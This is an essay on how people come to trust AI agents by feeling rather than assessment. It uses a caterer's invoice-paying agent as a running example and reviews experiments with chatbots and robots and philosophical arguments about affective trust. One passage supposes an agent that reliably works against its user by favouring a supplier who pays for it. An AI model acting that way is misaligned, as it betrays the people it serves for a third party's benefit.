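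One way to tell a reason from a rationalisation is to take it away. Suppose Ruth says she trusts the agent because the company tests every update, and then learns that it doesn't. If this was her reason, she should become less confident and perhaps check the next invoice herself. But she might instead say that the reviews are good and, when the reviews turn bad, that her sister has never had a problem. People can have several real reasons for trust, so moving from one to another proves little by itself. If she loses each reason in turn and her confidence never drops, it is more likely that they were rationalisations.

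Even if Ruth answers honestly, her answer may not affect what she does next. Nguyen describes Esi, a researcher who studies how memory fails and accepts that her own may be unreliable. When Esi remembers the time of a doctor's appointment, she goes without questioning it. In Nguyen's view, she still trusts her memory, because her doubts about it are general and never extend to a particular memory. Ruth could likewise give a thoughtful talk on the limits of AI agents and then approve an agent's payment without questioning it.

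A more useful question would be why she thinks this particular invoice is right. The Jyväskylä paper makes such questions more specific by dividing any use of technology into the action and its goal, the person acting, the technical artefact, the object acted on and the context. For a payment, Ruth would need grounds to think that the software is accurate, that the invoice is genuine and that nothing unusual has happened, such as a supplier changing its bank details. These questions are harder to answer from a general feeling that all is well.

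### How researchers measure it

Psychologists measure feeling-based trust mainly with questionnaires. In 2000, Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor published a scale for trust in computer systems that help people make decisions. Its items on feeling-based trust fall under two headings, "faith" and "personal attachment". Faith is roughly a willingness to believe the system when the user can't tell whether it is right, and attachment covers liking the system and missing it if it were gone. But the scale was made for systems that give advice, and someone who believes a system's advice may not be willing to let it spend money.

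To build a trust scale designed for AI, Shang and colleagues took 56 adjectives from five earlier models of trust, including those of McAllister and of Madsen and Gregor. They removed synonyms and gave each remaining adjective an opposite, which produced 33 pairs such as "unreliable–reliable" and "apathetic–empathetic". Participants read a short scenario about an assistant and marked where it fell between the two words in each pair. The 32 versions of the scenarios varied in whether the assistant was a human or an AI, how trustworthy it was and in what way, how much was at stake, and whether the participant had used it before.

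The researchers recruited 200 people online and kept the answers of 151, each of whom rated two scenarios. A factor analysis, which looks for items whose ratings rise and fall together, found two groups that matched cognitive and affective trust. The researchers dropped six word pairs that did not clearly belong to one group, including "unpleasant–likable" and "insincere–sincere". The final scale has 27 pairs, 18 for cognitive trust and nine for affective trust. "Unpleasant–likable" went with both kinds of trust, a small sign that liking is hard to separate from either.

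The two groups of items were also strongly correlated (0.78), so participants who thought an assistant competent mostly thought it warm as well. Both parts of the scale had very high internal consistency, scoring 0.98 and 0.96 on a measure that normally runs from 0 to 1. Scores that high can mean that some items nearly repeat each other.

A second study was supposed to confirm the structure on new data, but the published figures suggest that the analysis tested the original items on the same data that had suggested the two groups. The reported 494 degrees of freedom match a two-factor model of the original 33 pairs, whereas the final 27 would give 323. The fit statistics also imply a sample of about 300 responses, which matches the 302 from the first study and not the 88 from the second. The two-part structure may well be right, but this is weaker support than an independent confirmation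 would be.

In the second study, 44 participants read two conversations in which someone told a chatbot about feeling lonely. ChatGPT had written one set of replies to inspire affective trust and the other set not to. The warmer chatbot scored 0.95 points higher on the seven-point affective scale and 0.80 points higher on the cognitive scale, so its manner raised ratings of competence almost as much as ratings of warmth. That may be reasonable here, because responding kindly is part of comforting a lonely person well, but it would be a mistake to judge an agent's competence at processing invoices by its warmth.

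A third study, with 168 participants, varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately in conversations about a Wi-Fi problem and a quarrel between people. When the chatbot seemed incompetent, a warm manner raised overall trust by about 1.7 points on a seven-point scale. When it seemed competent, warmth made almost no difference. Shang and colleagues suggest this effect could be useful where people struggle to judge a system's competence, but they warn that it could encourage too much trust, and they recommend emotional appeals only for reliable systems. The warning seems more important than the possible use, because warmth raised trust most where trust was least justified. All of these participants were reading about or looking at someone else's exchange and had nothing to lose.

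The scale also doesn't measure the sense of security that matters for someone in Ruth's position. Users rate the agent on nine affective pairs, which cover whether it seems caring, sensitive, patient and so on. Ruth might rate her agent as very caring and still read every invoice, or find it cold and feel no need to check anything. Madsen and Gregor's faith items come closer to measuring her sense of security. Neither scale can establish whether her trust is rationally grounded, because one set of answers doesn't show what she would do if the evidence changed.

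### Ryan's argument that AI can't be trusted

Asking whether an AI agent is "caring" or "uncaring" assumes that the question makes sense. Ryan argues that people cannot properly trust AI in the affective sense at all. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. To trust someone affectively is to expect them to act out of goodwill, and to be favourably moved by the fact that you are counting on them.
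2. Only something that can consciously feel can be moved in this way. Nothing matters to a thing that feels nothing.
3. AI systems have no conscious feelings. Designers can program them to imitate emotional reactions, but the imitation involves no feeling towards the user.
4. AI systems therefore cannot be proper objects of affective trust.

Ryan's point about responsibility belongs to a separate argument about the normative account of trust. On that account, trusting someone means expecting them to do what they ought to do. They must therefore be able to understand what you entrust to them, and you must be able to hold them responsible if they let you down. Ryan argues that AI systems cannot bear moral responsibility. It remains with the people and companies that develop and use them, even when a system acts in ways its designers did not foresee. If a fault in a self-driving car's software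 causes a crash, the manufacturer can't excuse itself by pointing to the car's autonomy.

This leaves the rational account, on which trust is a prediction from evidence. Ryan agrees that AI meets this account's conditions but says that the account describes reliance rather than trust. Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal trouble. The women can predict that he will behave, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. If he stopped behaving, they would be disappointed but could not claim that he had betrayed them. Ryan says the same of a computer that won't start or a dog that tears up the couch.

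The first argument is valid only if its conclusion is about proper objects of trust. Its first step is about what the truster expects, and people can expect goodwill from something that has none. They are mistaken, but they still have the attitude that Jones describes. Ryan seems to accept this, and calls such cases "misplaced trust".

The third step is easier to dispute. Ryan limits the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific or limited tasks, and sets general AI aside as speculative. An agent that writes emails, plans a week and pays suppliers doesn't fit the narrow category well, so the claim that it feels nothing needs an argument that doesn't rely on the system being limited. The agent may still feel nothing, since a system could handle a wide range of tasks without feeling.

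Ryan's argument from betrayal is also weaker than it looks. Nguyen points out that people speak of being betrayed by their own memory, by their hands and, after an earthquake, by the ground. A collapsing bookshelf is only annoying, but a phone that starts scrolling at random provokes a sharper reaction. Nguyen argues that this is because people have made the phone part of how they act, so its failure feels like the failure of a part of themselves. Even if talk of betrayal here is only a manner of speaking, as Ryan could reply, the sharper reaction still needs explaining, and it does not seem to depend on thinking that the phone had good intentions.

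### Replies to the argument

Ryan discusses an earlier position of the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who agrees that machines don't meet the full criteria for trust but argues that they can still produce "quasi-trust" when they appear to people as something like another person. Ryan answers that quasi-trust is simply misplaced trust, which may deceive people about what AI can do and obscure the responsibility of the companies that make it. Coeckelbergh's approach is more useful for explaining why Ruth might feel safe with an agent that has a name and a friendly face, while Ryan's is more useful for judging whether that feeling is justified.

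Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, also opposes applying trust to AI, but thinks that pointing to what AI lacks is not enough. That approach denies an attitude that some people have, and it has to explain why we can trust other non-human things, such as animals and institutions. As Viehoff describes it, Al's alternative starts from what trust is for. Trusting a person can give them a reason to do what they are trusted to do. If Ruth tells a driver that a wedding depends on him, he may set off earlier. Al argues that artefacts can't be motivated in this way.

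Viehoff asks a more practical question about which concept of trust would be best for people to have. If everyone understood and used the same concept, Viehoff argues, it wouldn't matter much whether it covered AI. But people use the word differently, and critics tend to overlook a drawback of restricting trust to people, which is that nobody could then distrust AI either. Ruth could say that she doesn't rely on her agent for payments, but on a busy day she may have to. Saying that she distrusts it lets her express that she is using it while watching it closely.

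An agent can reliably act against its user's interests, for example by favouring a supplier who pays for it, so critics could not quite substitute the word "unreliable" here. Ryan would direct Ruth's distrust at the company, which is the right target for blame, but she would still need to be wary of the agent's recommendations. Viehoff describes a proposal by the philosopher Philip Nickel that separates trust from blame in this way, so that people can trust an AI system to serve its purpose and hold its designers responsible if it fails.

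Others look for a position between full trust and mere reliance. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) note in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* that if trust is only a matter of evidence, it is hard to say how trustworthy AI differs from reliable AI, but if trust requires goodwill, "trustworthy AI" looks like a category mistake. In *Trust, Trustworthiness and the Moral Dimension in human-AI Interactions*, Donati rejects both the view that all trust in AI is misplaced and the view that people can trust AI as they trust each other. Donati argues that dealings with autonomous systems have a moral complexity that goes beyond relying on an inanimate object. That seems true of an agent that writes to Ruth's clients in her name, though it does not by itself show that what goes beyond reliance is trust.

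These replies don't affect Everett and colleagues' earlier point that people may trust AI whether or not they should. They add in their review that people apply social rules to machines and attribute personalities to them. In one virtual-reality experiment, participants conformed to the moral judgements of AI avatars, as people do with groups of humans. Feeling-based trust in AI can therefore be real, and affect what people check, even if the AI has no feelings.

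Ryan's argument could still convince Ruth that her agent doesn't care about her. If she felt safe because she thought it did, she would then have a reason to open Tuesday's invoice. But if she felt safe because she had stopped asking whether the agent would get things right, she could accept the argument and leave the invoice closed, since her feeling of security didn't depend on the agent caring about her.

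## The claim that feeling takes over from assessment

A familiar explanation for how Ruth came to feel safe is that she began by judging the agent's work, the work was good, and over the months a feeling of security grew and replaced her judgement. Psychologists first gave this explanation for trust between couples and colleagues, and engineers applied it to machines decades before anyone had a personal agent. It combines several claims, some much better supported than others.

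### From couples to control rooms

In *Trust in Close Relationships* (1985), the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna divided trust in a partner into predictability, dependability and faith. People find a partner predictable after seeing the same behaviour many times, and dependable after drawing a conclusion about the partner's character, especially from occasions when the partner could have let them down. Faith is a feeling of security about situations the couple has never faced, such as a long illness. The researchers expected trust to develop roughly in that order, since each part relies less directly on what the partner has done. Because they surveyed established couples only once, they could show that the three parts are distinct but not that anyone moves from one to the next.

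In the mid-1990s, Roy Lewicki and Barbara Bunker turned the idea into three stages of trust in working relationships. Colleagues first trust each other because each would lose something by cheating. As they get to know each other, they trust because they can predict what the other will do. In a few relationships, they come to share each other's aims so fully that either can act for the other unsupervised.

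The boldest version of the claim is a diagram in *Not So Different After All* (1998), by Denise Rousseau and colleagues. Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026), in *What's on your mind?*, describe it as a fixed "bandwidth" that calculation and relational trust share, with rational assessment gradually giving way to emotion. A fixed width carries the strong assumption that one part can grow only if the other shrinks. Suppose Ruth's trust starts with eight units of confidence from checked drafts and two units of felt security, and three months later she has eight of each. Assessment has fallen from 80% to 50% of her trust, and a fixed band can only show this as assessment shrinking, although its amount hasn't changed.

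Bonnie Muir, who studied how operators supervise industrial machinery, proposed in 1987 that trust in machines would also grow from predictability to dependability to faith. John Lee and Neville Moray then had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which a pump sometimes failed, and in 1992 they described trust in automation in terms of the machine's performance, process and purpose. These correspond roughly to the three parts of trust between partners, but purpose differs from faith. Faith in a partner goes beyond the evidence, whereas an operator can find out what a machine's designers built it to do.

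The order of the stages has held up less well than the categories. Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir concluded in a 2015 review that trust in automation often develops in the reverse order, because many people start with faith in a new machine and learn how predictable it is only by using it. Ning and colleagues likewise describe stage models in which a person's general disposition to trust comes first and learned trust replaces it. This is a problem for the story about Ruth, because feeling can't take over from assessment in someone who trusted by feeling from the start.

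### Three claims in one story

The story could mean any of the following:

1. Feeling is added to assessment.
2. Feeling gains weight relative to assessment.
3. Assessment loses its grounds.

Feeling would be added if Ruth grew fond of the agent, or came to feel safe with it, while judging its work as carefully as before. To show this, researchers would have to measure both kinds of trust in the same people several times and find that the feeling rose while the judgement held steady.

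The claim about weight concerns what drives Ruth's reliance. Suppose researchers ask how competent she finds the agent and how safe she feels with it, then count the payments she approves unopened. In the first week, her competence rating might predict the count well and her feeling of safety hardly at all. By the third month, the reverse might be true, even if neither rating had changed. So researchers can't tell whether feeling has gained weight just by checking whether its score has risen. The shift doesn't have to be a mistake either, because Ruth should follow a vague unease if it picks out bad invoices better than her deliberate checks do.

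Ruth's trust is no longer based on assessment when it stops depending on evidence that she has and would act on. To test for this, researchers have to change the evidence and see whether her trust changes too. If they planted one mistake in the first week and another in the third month, a smaller reaction to the second would be weak evidence that anything had gone wrong with her trust, because a perfectly rational user would also react less to the later mistake. With the uniform prior used for her payments, a fault after three clean runs raises her expected failure rate from 20% to 33%. A fault after 300 clean runs raises it from 0.33% to 0.66%.

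A better test would be to tell users that a different model now does the work, since someone with well-grounded trust should then start checking again. But a user who didn't might be tired or acting out of habit. To show that feeling had taken over, researchers would also need to find that the users who felt safest increased their checking least.

### Three conversations with a robot

Ning and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that measured both kinds of trust repeatedly. They wanted to test with a robot whether affective trust needs repeated interaction, as designers of computational models had assumed from research on people.

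The researchers recruited 40 people through personal networks, most of them students or recent graduates aged 21 to 35. Each had three conversations with a robot called Navel, which acted as a research assistant exploring a newly found deck of divination cards. In each conversation, the participant described a personal concern and drew a card, and Navel interpreted its symbols and asked how they might apply. With half of the participants, Navel had a lively face, used their names, remembered earlier topics and thanked them for being its "research buddy". With the rest, it kept a neutral face and a distant tone. After each conversation, participants filled in a questionnaire on cognitive and affective trust.

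Affective trust rose from an average of 4.51 after the first conversation to 4.86 after the third, a modest gain of 0.37 standard deviations. Cognitive trust changed less, and the change was not statistically significant (p = .093). Ning and colleagues conclude that cognitive trust develops early while affective trust emerges gradually. (They print p = .010 for the overall effect of time on affective trust, but the F statistic beside it implies about .035.)

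The robot's manner made more difference to affective trust than time did. Manner accounted for about 14% of the variation in ratings, and time for under 3%. Participants rated the warm robot 5.07 and the neutral one 4.36. The warm robot also scored higher on cognitive trust (4.63 against 4.30), although the two were equally competent. The difference in cognitive trust could be due to chance (p = .087), but it is in the same direction as Shang and colleagues' finding that a warm chatbot seems more competent.

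This gives some support to the claim that feeling is added to assessment, but less than the conclusion suggests. Time accounted for about 2.6% of the variation in affective trust and 1.4% in cognitive trust. Only one of these effects was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two differ, and Ning and colleagues don't report a direct comparison. "Gradually" is also not quite accurate, because participants first rated their trust after a whole conversation, when affective trust already averaged 4.51, and most of the later gain came between the first conversation and the second.

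The experiment provides little evidence about how much weight participants gave to feeling when deciding whether to rely on the robot. The closest measure of reliance was how personal a topic they chose to raise. Among participants who met the warm robot, more intimate topics were associated with higher affective trust. But Ning and colleagues calculated this association across all three rounds together, so it can't show whether feeling mattered more by the end.

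The experiment also could not show that participants' trust stopped depending on evidence, because Navel performed consistently throughout and they had no failures to ignore. Some of the growth in affective trust looks like learning. One participant said it came "when I realize Navel gives emotional support", which is a fairly good reason to trust the robot if emotional support is what you want from it.

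The result closest to Ruth's situation is that participants grew surer of their cognitive trust ratings, by 0.64 standard deviations between the first and third conversations, although the ratings themselves barely changed. More observation should normally make people surer, but these participants could learn only how Navel talked and whether they found it helpful. They could not learn whether it was correct, because the cards came in a fixed order with largely scripted interpretations, and divination has no right answers to check against. This may also be why cognitive trust stayed flat. By contrast, a user who checks an agent that pays invoices will sometimes catch it making a clear mistake.

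The whole session took about 45 minutes, so it may have captured little more than a first impression. *How Does Children's Anthropomorphism of a Social Robot Develop Over Time?* (2024) questioned eight- and nine-year-olds six times and found that their tendency to see a robot as humanlike peaked after the first interaction. Adults may differ, but some of what Ning and colleagues recorded could be novelty. The cards also came in a fixed order, so a more affecting third card, rather than repeated use, could have raised the ratings in the third round. And young people recruited through the researchers' own networks may have judged the robot more kindly than a caterer would judge software that had just annoyed a client.

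### When the adviser loses money

*Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which the evidence for trusting a chatbot got worse partway through. In each of seven rounds, 132 students in Shanghai received 100 virtual coins and decided how many to invest on the advice of a chatbot called Tobi. A research assistant in a nearby room secretly typed Tobi's messages. The researchers arranged for everyone to lose money in the fourth and sixth rounds, and asked participants to rate their trust from 0 to 10 after each result.

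Trust followed the results closely. It climbed from 7.40 to 8.23 over the first three rounds, fell to 6.18 after the first loss, recovered to 7.34, fell to 5.53 after the second loss and ended at 7.06. The second loss lowered the average rating by 1.81 points, nearly as much as the 2.05-point drop after the first. Both drops should have been smaller if good early results had made people feel secure whatever happened next. A rational observer would also have reacted less to the second loss, because on the simple estimate used for Ruth's payments, the expected failure rate would rise by 13 percentage points after the first loss and by nine after the second. Rating points are not probabilities, but there is no sign here that people became unresponsive.

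The researchers call these ratings "affective trust", which is misleading because a single trust rating, given straight after seeing a profit or a loss, could just as well reflect a judgement of competence. They measured what they call cognitive trust only once, at the end, so the experiment can't show one kind of trust growing relative to the other.

Participants' investments are harder to interpret. After the first loss, the average investment fell from about 76 coins to 71. After the second, when trust was at its lowest, it rose from 74 to 79, the highest of any round. The researchers suggest that people went all in because it was the last round. Because the coins were virtual and the top five players won prizes, that would have been a sensible gamble for anyone who was behind.

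Tobi's manner affected how far trust fell after the same loss. Tobi talked to half of the participants like a friend and to the others like a servant, addressing them as "master". After the first loss, trust in the servant fell by 2.58 points and trust in the friend by only 1.53. The researchers had predicted the opposite, expecting a friend's failure to feel like a betrayal. This is the best evidence in either experiment that a social manner can make people respond less to an agent's performance, but it doesn't show feeling taking over with use. Participants met the friendly manner in the first round, when they already invested about ten coins more with the friend than with the servant. The fall in investment, which measured behaviour, also did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers credit the friendly chatbot with helping to repair trust, but their tests found no significant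 difference in recovery.

It isn't clear which group responded better. The servant's clients may have overreacted to one loss in four rounds. The researchers don't set a standard for how much a loss should have affected people, and without one we can't say that friendliness made them less rational.

### Trust over months and years

Months of use could have effects that a laboratory session would miss. Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley's *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reviews experiments on how people come to trust different forms of AI. Trust in physical robots tended to start low and grow with experience, much as it does between people. Trust in virtual AI, such as an assistant with a name but no body, often started high and fell with use. Navel is a physical robot and Ruth's agent is virtual, so the growth in trust that Ning and colleagues observed may not apply to her. But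 the systems in the review were much weaker than current agents. If trust fell because the assistants disappointed people, it may fall less often now that agents usually complete their tasks.

The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, ran one of the few projects to follow the same people for months. Its *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* contains six surveys of an American sample, taken every two months from September 2024 to July 2025. The researchers asked people about their favourite AI system, so the answers mostly concern chatbots. They also predate the personal agents of 2026.

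Luther and Sarigül's *From Tools to Companions?* used the panel to test a claim close to the one that feeling is added. They predicted that people would come to see AI less as a tool and more as a social actor, and that this would go with greater closeness and stronger intentions to use it. Instead, people came to see AI more as a tool, and their intention to use it started high and declined, with a slight upturn. Whether someone saw AI as a tool or a social actor made no difference to how close they felt to it over time.

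This counts against the idea that users come to feel something like friendship for their software. It counts less against a growing feeling of security, because on Nguyen's account people can stop questioning a rope or a shopping list without thinking of it as a companion. Ruth could regard her agent as a tool, like her oven, and still rarely open its invoices.

Klein and Utz, in *Tool or Social Actor?*, examined how credible people found AI across four waves of the same panel. At any one time, people who saw AI as a social actor found it more credible, apparently because they enjoyed it more, felt more social presence and thought it more intelligent. But when Klein and Utz separated lasting differences between people from changes within each person, they found no support for this chain of effects over time. The same people may tend both to warm to AI and to believe it. If so, comparing warm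 users with cool ones would falsely suggest that trust develops.

WRKdefined's *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI*, a podcast summary, also reports a decline. It describes a six-wave study of just over 1,000 Americans across ten months, which matches the IWM panel. Participants became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. The fall was steepest for personal activities, while delegation of professional writing held fairly steady. According to WRKdefined, this reflects calibration rather than simple habituation.

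That interpretation goes too far, because a decline improves calibration only if people had been trusting too much. AI systems became more capable during those ten months, and some users may have grown more wary of systems that deserved more trust than before. People may also be unwilling to delegate for reasons other than distrust. For example, someone may think that AI would write a good letter to their mother and still want to write it themselves.

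The panel also shrank, from 1,007 people in the first wave to 514 in the sixth, while the share who used AI rose from 76% to 89%. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) reports these figures. They make the reported decline in willingness to delegate a little more impressive, because a sample with proportionally more users might be expected to become more willing. But an average can fall while some people's trust grows. Ruth is one of the people who gave an agent real work and kept using it. Those whose trust collapsed have mostly cancelled their subscriptions, so a study of continuing users would tend to show trust rising even if nobody's feelings had changed.

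Other evidence suggests that people become more willing to delegate over time. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) cites longitudinal studies in which this happened as AI improved. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), people who used an agent to coordinate schedules grew more comfortable letting it plan, with average ratings rising from roughly 5 out of 7 before use to about 6.5 afterwards. They became more comfortable letting it track the state of a task, work out the next step and flag unusual cases, but the increase was only marginally significant for fitting people into time slots. "Comfort" could mean a feeling of security or a judgement that the agent does well. The uneven increases suggest that at least some judgement was involved, since a general good feeling would probably have raised every rating about equally.

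Panel data of this kind could test whether feeling gains weight over time. According to IWM's *Database API Reference*, the surveys measured both closeness to a favourite AI and its perceived credibility in all six waves. If feeling gains weight, closeness should predict willingness to delegate better in the last wave than in the first, and credibility should predict it less well. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes a related preregistered analysis of whether changes in how useful or creepy a person finds AI predict their trust two months later, and whether trust then predicts delegation. Usefulness is mostly a judgement and creepiness mostly a feeling, so comparing their effects in early and late waves would also help test the claim. This comparison would not show whether trust had stopped being based on evidence, because the surveys didn't give people new evidence about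 their AI and measure their response.

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025), in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, interviewed experts at a logistics company who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. The experts had come to trust the system but still clearly pointed out its imperfections, which gave them reasons to limit that trust. The company kept trying to improve the system, and the resulting changes and inconsistencies disrupted their trust. This is roughly how people whose trust rests on rational assessment should react when a system they know well changes slightly.

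The expert planners also overrode correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being. Someone counting overrides would have recorded distrust, but the planners cared about something that the system's correct answer left out. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, concludes that long-term trust depends on transparency, consistency and professionals' interpersonal values as well as performance. That seems right, although interviews can't separate the planners' feelings from their judgements, and people describing several years of work may remember being more critical than they were.

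De Jong notes that most studies of AI-assisted decisions still take place in a single session. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which asked people about hypothetical agents, calls for studies of whether users keep the same limits on an agent's authority after it has succeeded or failed. The logistics experts are an encouraging case, but they had advantages that Ruth lacks. Planning was their job, and a bad plan would have hurt their colleagues. They also noticed when the company changed the system, which Ruth might not.

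## Why feelings of security enter

Ruth feels safer with her agent in the third month than she did in the first week. Researchers have proposed several causes for feelings like hers. Some would make her feel safer with every month of use. Others would have their full effect on the first day, so they might explain why she feels safe but not why the feeling grew.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

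Ruth's evidence about the agent will never be complete. She would need about 31 years of payments without a problem before she could stop guarding against a rare $100,000 loss, but the wedding is on Saturday. To use the agent for payments at all, she has to act while some doubt remains.

The sociologist Guido Möllering calls the next step suspension, which means treating the remaining uncertainty as if it had turned out well. *The Leap of Faith* (Möllering, 2006) argues that trust draws on reasons, routines and experience that builds up as people deal with each other, but that even together these aren't enough to produce trust. The idea comes from Georg Simmel, who wrote in 1907 that trust contains a "further element" resembling religious faith. He contrasted it with a farmer's belief that the crops will grow, which is only weak knowledge from past experience. Niklas Luhmann and Anthony Giddens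 both built on Simmel's work, and Giddens agreed that trust needs "a leap to commitment". If they are right, two people with the same evidence could trust to very different degrees. *The Nature of Trust* (Möllering, 2001) similarly argues that people's grounds for trust are much more weakly linked to their trustful expectations than researchers usually assume.

On a film crew, for example, specialists who have never met, and may never meet again, depend on each other within hours. Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer noticed that members of such groups act as if they trust each other, although they have no shared history that could have produced that trust. They do have some reasons for it, since everyone's reputation depends on the film and they know roughly what a camera operator does. But they start filming without knowing whether this particular camera operator is any good.

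Ruth doesn't need suspension to leave a $50 email unread. She can fully accept that it may contain a mistake and still not check it, because the expected loss is less than the cost of checking. Möllering agrees that such well-structured problems can be solved without reference to trust. Suspension matters for the payments, where she goes ahead even though her evidence falls short.

Setting uncertainty aside can also be reasonable. According to *Why do we trust?* (Möllering, 2006), people who do this know they may have to consider the uncertainty again if the facts contradict their expectations. Ruth could approve Saturday's payments without worrying, then start worrying on Monday when a supplier complains. Her trust would no longer have a rational basis if she became unable to reconsider the uncertainty, perhaps because she had forgotten that she set it aside.

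Suspension alone does not explain why Ruth's feeling grew. Her doubts were greatest on the first day, so she should have had the most uncertainty to set aside then, and less as she read more drafts. But Luhmann described a "principle of gradualness", by which people start with small commitments and make larger ones over time. If Ruth lets the agent handle larger payments each month, she may have more uncertainty to set aside even as she gathers more evidence.

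Routine is more likely to make the feeling grow with time. Giddens used the term "ontological security" for people's confidence that the world will carry on much as before, and thought that everyday routines sustain it. Approving payments each morning could become one of these routines. In *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism*, Möllering also argues that established roles and routines can make trust seem normal, though it still depends on a leap. His argument is plausible, but it mostly concerns what trust must involve. The film crews show that people can act as if they trusted strangers, but not whether they feel secure when they do.

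### When nothing has gone wrong

Ruth may also feel safe simply because nothing has alarmed her. *Trust in automation* (John Lee and Katrina See, 2004) reviews research on emotion that suggests how this could happen. In one gambling experiment, healthy participants reacted physically to a large loss, measured as a change in their skin's electrical conductance. Later, their skin reacted before they made a risky choice, and they began to avoid risky options before they could say which ones were risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex lacked these reactions and did much worse.

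In this experiment, the sense of danger came from people's own losses. Someone who has never seen their agent fail has no such losses to learn from, so they would feel calm even with an agent prone to rare disasters.

On this account, Ruth's feeling of security should grow with every uneventful month, whether or not she reads anything. After 300 checked payments and 3,000 unopened ones, she might have only as much evidence as 600 checks would give her, but she has experienced 3,300 payments without trouble. She could therefore feel much more secure than her evidence justifies, even if she reasons correctly about the payments she checked.

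The nearest evidence comes from studies of robots, summarised in *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Xu and Howard found that people continued to trust robots that performed well at the start, while early errors lowered trust persistently. Desai and colleagues found that trust fell more sharply when a competent robot became unreliable than when a robot had failed all along. So a good start may influence trust more than it should, but a good record can also make a later failure more of a shock.

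Neither finding quite fits Ruth's case. She caught a wrong delivery date in the first week, so if Xu and Howard's result applied to her, her trust should have stayed low. Both studies were also about trust in the robot's competence. Neither shows a feeling of safety growing faster than the evidence for it, which this explanation depends on.

### Analysis, analogy and feeling

Lee and See argue that people come to trust a machine by three routes. The first is analysis, where they estimate how it will perform from what they know, as in the rule for deciding when to check. The second is analogy, where they extend to the machine the trust they have in the category they put it in. For example, people trust an engineer they know nothing about partly because of how engineers are trained and regulated. The third is feeling, an emotional response when the machine meets or violates their expectations.

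Ruth can feel safe by analogy before she has any record of the agent's work to analyse, because the agent comes from a large company and another caterer says it is marvellous. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms happened counteracted this effect.

The routes also interact, and Lee and See think that feeling influences analysis more than the reverse. Like Lahno, they think that trust shapes what people notice, so even if Ruth analyzes the facts carefully, her feelings may already have influenced which facts she noticed.

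People rely more on feeling when other ways of judging an agent are hard to use. For example, an agent that reads an inbox, compares four quotes and chooses a supplier is difficult to analyse on a phone. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when complexity and unexpected situations make a full understanding impractical. They also argue that emotions can guide people when no rule applies and they cannot spare the attention to calculate. Shang and colleagues add that, because AI is complex, people often seem to need a "leap of faith" in its hidden processes. They cite studies in which people had trouble spotting an AI system's errors even with explanations.

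If complexity were the only cause, Ruth would rely on feeling about as much on the ninetieth day as on the first, because the agent would be just as hard to understand. She might even come to understand it better. She would probably rely more on feeling if she gave the agent more kinds of work or had less time to think about it, and both could easily happen in wedding season.

Trusting by feeling can work well if a person has real signals to learn from. Shoshana Zuboff, who studied workplaces as they brought in computers, quotes a boiler operator who used to judge how a boiler was running by its sounds and the colour of the fire. The operator felt uncomfortable once a computer system took these cues away, and that unease was informative because it reflected the loss of real signals. Ruth's phone shows her the same approval request for a good payment as for a bad one, so her feelings are based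 on very little information.

### Attention in place of competence

An agent's attentiveness could make it seem capable. Manor and colleagues tested this with a robotic dog and 80 students. Each student took turns with the dog searching an outdoor area for cubes with symbols that would decode a two-word message. A hidden researcher controlled the dog. With half of the students, the dog found useful cubes. With the rest, it found only one useful cube and otherwise stopped at useless ones or found nothing.

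The researchers also varied the dog's attentiveness. The attentive dog followed students during their turns, ran and hopped when they found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when they found a useless one. The inattentive dog kept its distance and didn't react.

Each student and the dog then worked through nine visual reasoning puzzles. Before the student answered, the dog stood next to the answer it suggested, which was wrong for five of the puzzles. Nobody told the students whether they or the dog had been right. The researchers counted how often students copied the wrong suggestions, then gave the students a questionnaire on cognitive and affective trust.

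Among students who had searched with a dog that mostly failed, those whose dog had been attentive copied its wrong answers more often (p = .05). They copied about as often as students who had searched with a competent dog, whose attentiveness made no clear difference. Cognitive trust scores followed the same pattern more strongly, as did the interviews. The table shows the share of students who expressed high trust in the dog's competence when interviewed.

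| | Attentive dog | Inattentive dog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found useful cubes | 72% | 68% |
| Mostly failed | 68% | 30% |

One student said of the attentive dog that failed, "it made me feel that I could count on it". Others sympathised with it because they made mistakes themselves. Attentiveness affected questionnaire scores more than competence did, although the scale was meant to measure judgements of competence. The published statistics imply that attentiveness accounted for about 31% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, and competence for about 8%.

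The result is striking, but there are reasons for caution. Each group had only about 20 students, so the lack of a detected difference between the attentive dog that failed and the competent dogs doesn't show that students trusted them equally. The attentive dog also reacted correctly to the students' own cubes, which was some evidence that it could tell useful symbols from useless ones even if it was bad at finding them. Affective trust averaged only 3.5 out of 7 for attentive dogs, against 2.4 for inattentive ones, so most of these students probably didn't feel very close to the dog.

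The experiment took place in a single session, so it shows an early effect but can't show whether the effect grows. Manor and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that people expect robots to be practical machines, so an attentive robot exceeds their expectations and seems more capable in general. If so, the effect should fade, because once an agent has asked about Ruth's day every morning for three months, she will expect it to. The other is that people identify with a robot that seems to be trying its best, and that effect could last longer.

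Performance does not seem to create feelings of closeness in the same way. In *Trust Interplay*, Manor, Parush and Erel had 30 students solve 12 puzzles beside a robot that looked like a desk lamp. The robot gave ten students the right answer every time, gave another ten eight wrong answers, and scanned the screen without answering for the rest. When it answered, the screen showed whether it was right.

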